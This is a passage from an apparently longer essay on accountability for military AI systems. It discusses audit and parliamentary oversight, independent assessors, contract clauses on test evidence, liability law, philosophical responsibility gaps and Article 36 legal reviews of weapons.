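Auditors also have to wait for the department they are auditing. The Pentagon reviews GAO's drafts for sensitive information before publication. Between mid-May and mid-November 2023, it returned almost 70% of these reviews and 55% of its comments late, and GAO warned that such delays can hold up reports to Congress. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (August 2025) recommended that the Pentagon and GAO agree on procedures for highly sensitive information. Managers accepted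 the recommendation, but the inspector general still had to verify that they had acted on it.

### Legislatures

Congress can order an audit, hold hearings and withhold money. It can also act on GAO's old recommendations to make the Pentagon define which organisations are responsible for what in AI and plan its AI workforce. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department had plenty of principals but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026, Senators Reed, Warner and Coons wrote that recent events had made them concerned that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

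The British Parliament has less to work with. On responsible AI, it has the ministry's public summary of the annual statements. The summary says the ministry can lead by example if it acts on "the report's recommendations" but doesn't list them, so members can't ask which ones it has carried out. The National Audit Office can examine the ministry for Parliament. Select committees can call witnesses and request papers, but in practice ministers decide which secret papers committee members see.

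A ministry has good reasons to keep some results secret. An intruder could exploit the finding that the vehicle misses people who crouch in wet camouflage. Confirmation from an outside assessor that the vehicle met its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters would be useful to a committee and of very little use to an intruder. A ministry could therefore publish the claim, the number of encounters, the assessor's name and the verdict, and keep the failure conditions secret. But a ministry can also classify a result because it is embarrassing, so somebody outside the programme should be able to challenge the classification.

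### Remedies and their objections

*Cleared outside assessors.* A cleared assessor could read the classified trial report and tell Parliament whether it supports the claim. Finding such people is the first difficulty. The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists quality, skills and access to information among the obstacles facing the whole market, and defence assessors also need security clearance and knowledge of weapons. Many who qualify have worked for the ministry or its suppliers and may hope to do so again.

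A supplier that chooses its own assessor can avoid strict ones, and an assessor that depends on the ministry for fees and clearances has a reason to soften its findings. A central office could assign assessors and pay them from a common fund, but this would cost money and create a queue, which is a problem for a force trying to field a model within 30 days.

*Contract clauses on evidence.* The vehicle's contract could entitle the army to:

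- every test result for the delivered version, including failures
- notice before any retraining or change of component
- permission to run its own tests and show the results to an assessor or auditor
- the relevant records after an accident, even if the supplier has lost interest in the product

Suppliers will charge for contract clauses that require them to hand over records, and a small firm may not be able to afford to comply. A large AI company with millions of civilian customers may refuse, since the army is a minor buyer. A supplier also can't promise records that belong to another company. If the army can't get the records, it has to rely on its own tests, use the model only where a miss would do little harm, or buy something else. The clauses are also useless if nobody has time to read the records.

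*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, proposes a common system-card template for documenting an AI system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Its main advantage is that buyers can compare suppliers' answers and see gaps, such as missing information about training data, before signing a contract. But suppliers would fill in much of the card themselves, so an assessor would need to check their answers against the records.

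I would start with the contract clauses, because an assessor with no right to the records can't do much.

### Accepting a risk, signing a case, being liable

Suppose the vehicle hits a mechanic crouching by the road. Two people may have signed documents about the vehicle, and their signatures mean different things.

The risk owner accepted the risk, deciding to go ahead although some danger remained. An engineer or assessor signed the safety case, stating that the evidence supported its claims. Neither signature settles who has to pay the mechanic, because liability is determined by a court or a statute. The engineer may have signed an honest case that turned out to be wrong, and the risk owner may have relied on a summary that left out the wet-night misses.

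In Britain, an injured soldier can sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence, and in 2013 the Supreme Court allowed some claims over equipment used in Iraq to go to trial. The safety regulator can't prosecute the ministry as it could a private company, but it can issue a formal censure. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 ruling in *Feres* bars soldiers from suing the government over injuries connected with their service.

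Under *Boyle*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, an American supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. Trained networks fit this test badly, because a specification such as "misses at most 1 person in 1,000" is precise about the result but barely describes the design. The duty to warn is more useful here, since it gives suppliers a reason to disclose failed tests and keep proof that they did.

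The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* sets out principles under which Pentagon personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but the principles don't name individuals. The vehicle's safety case should name the person responsible for each decision, including who decided that headlamps were good enough and who lifted the ban.

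### The accountability gap

Some philosophers think that carefully naming who is responsible can't solve the problem. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. The makers and operators of a learning machine partly lose both abilities. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon attacks people who have surrendered, the programmer may have disclosed its limits, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons would be wrong.

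The supply vehicle example suggests one reply. The risk owner can't predict which person the network will miss, but does know that a vehicle at its limit will miss somebody about every 50 days. People are routinely responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others, even when they don't know who will get hurt. If the speed was too high for that miss rate, the owner made a bad decision before the accident.

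In another reply, Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be shared among the people who set the conditions for their use, including commanders. The worry is that many people may each have made a small, excusable contribution to a death. For example, a data contractor might mislabel some pictures, an engineer might trust the labels, and a tired officer might sign off. A good evidence trail would show what each of them knew, but it might also show that none of them did anything bad enough to punish.

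Blame can also fall on an operator who had little control over the system, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The supervisor with a stop button is an obvious candidate, since they have less than half a second to act after the vehicle fails to brake. Calling that person "the human in charge" would protect the risk owner and the supplier more than the mechanic.

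Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps, concerning blame, explanation, public accountability, and people's awareness of their duties. Auditable evidence is most useful for explanation and public accountability, because officials can use it to show what they decided and why. It helps less with blame. If a carefully tested vehicle hits someone, and its owner had openly and reasonably accepted that risk, there may be nobody to blame, as there may be when a well-maintained brake fails. The injured person still needs compensation, and a ministry could pay it without requiring proof of fault.

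Criminal law leaves a wider accountability gap for weapons. Grave breaches of the laws of war generally require wilful conduct, so an officer who honestly relied on a mistaken test report would probably not be guilty of one. The state can still be responsible for what its forces did and owe the victims compensation, but this does not satisfy those who think an individual should be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

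### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its defence department reviews the legality of weapons under its own policies. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews.

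An unarmed supply vehicle is probably not a weapon, so suppose the army fits the gun discussed earlier. The lawyers first need to know how the army means to use it and where. They then ask whether treaties ban this kind of weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For a gun that selects targets with a neural network, the last question depends heavily on evidence:

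- how often the network takes a civilian, a medic or a surrendering soldier for a target, in the places where the army would use it
- how its errors change in rain, in smoke, or when an enemy tries to deceive it
- what it does when it loses contact with its operator
- whether an operator can cancel an attack in time
- which version the army tested

A lawyer can't be expected to notice that 3,000 camera frames came from only 100 encounters. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states draw on military, technical, medical and environmental expertise as well as law, and that they review existing weapons after modifications. Retraining could count as a modification if it changes what the gun attacks, but there is no settled threshold for how large a change in a network requires a new review.

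A safety case can't replace this review, because it leaves out the weapon's intended effect on a lawful target. A treaty bans lasers designed to blind enemy soldiers permanently, even though such a laser might be safe for its crew. Conversely, a lawful shell could be too unstable to store on a ship. The law also has no equivalent of the army's limit of 1 miss in 1,000, so meeting that limit would not show that the gun is lawful.

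The same trial report can serve both the safety engineer and the lawyer if the team plans for it. The engineer might ask only whether the gun endangers civilians near the road, while the lawyer would also need separate counts of medics and surrendering soldiers. If the team recorded every person as either "soldier" or "civilian", somebody would have to go back to the footage to count those two groups.

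Even a favourable review doesn't authorise any particular attack. The commander still has to take precautions, distinguish fighters from civilians and judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The review can set conditions on use, such as no firing in villages, but those conditions have to reach the commander. If the review is too secret for the unit to read, somebody has to write the conditions into the unit's orders.
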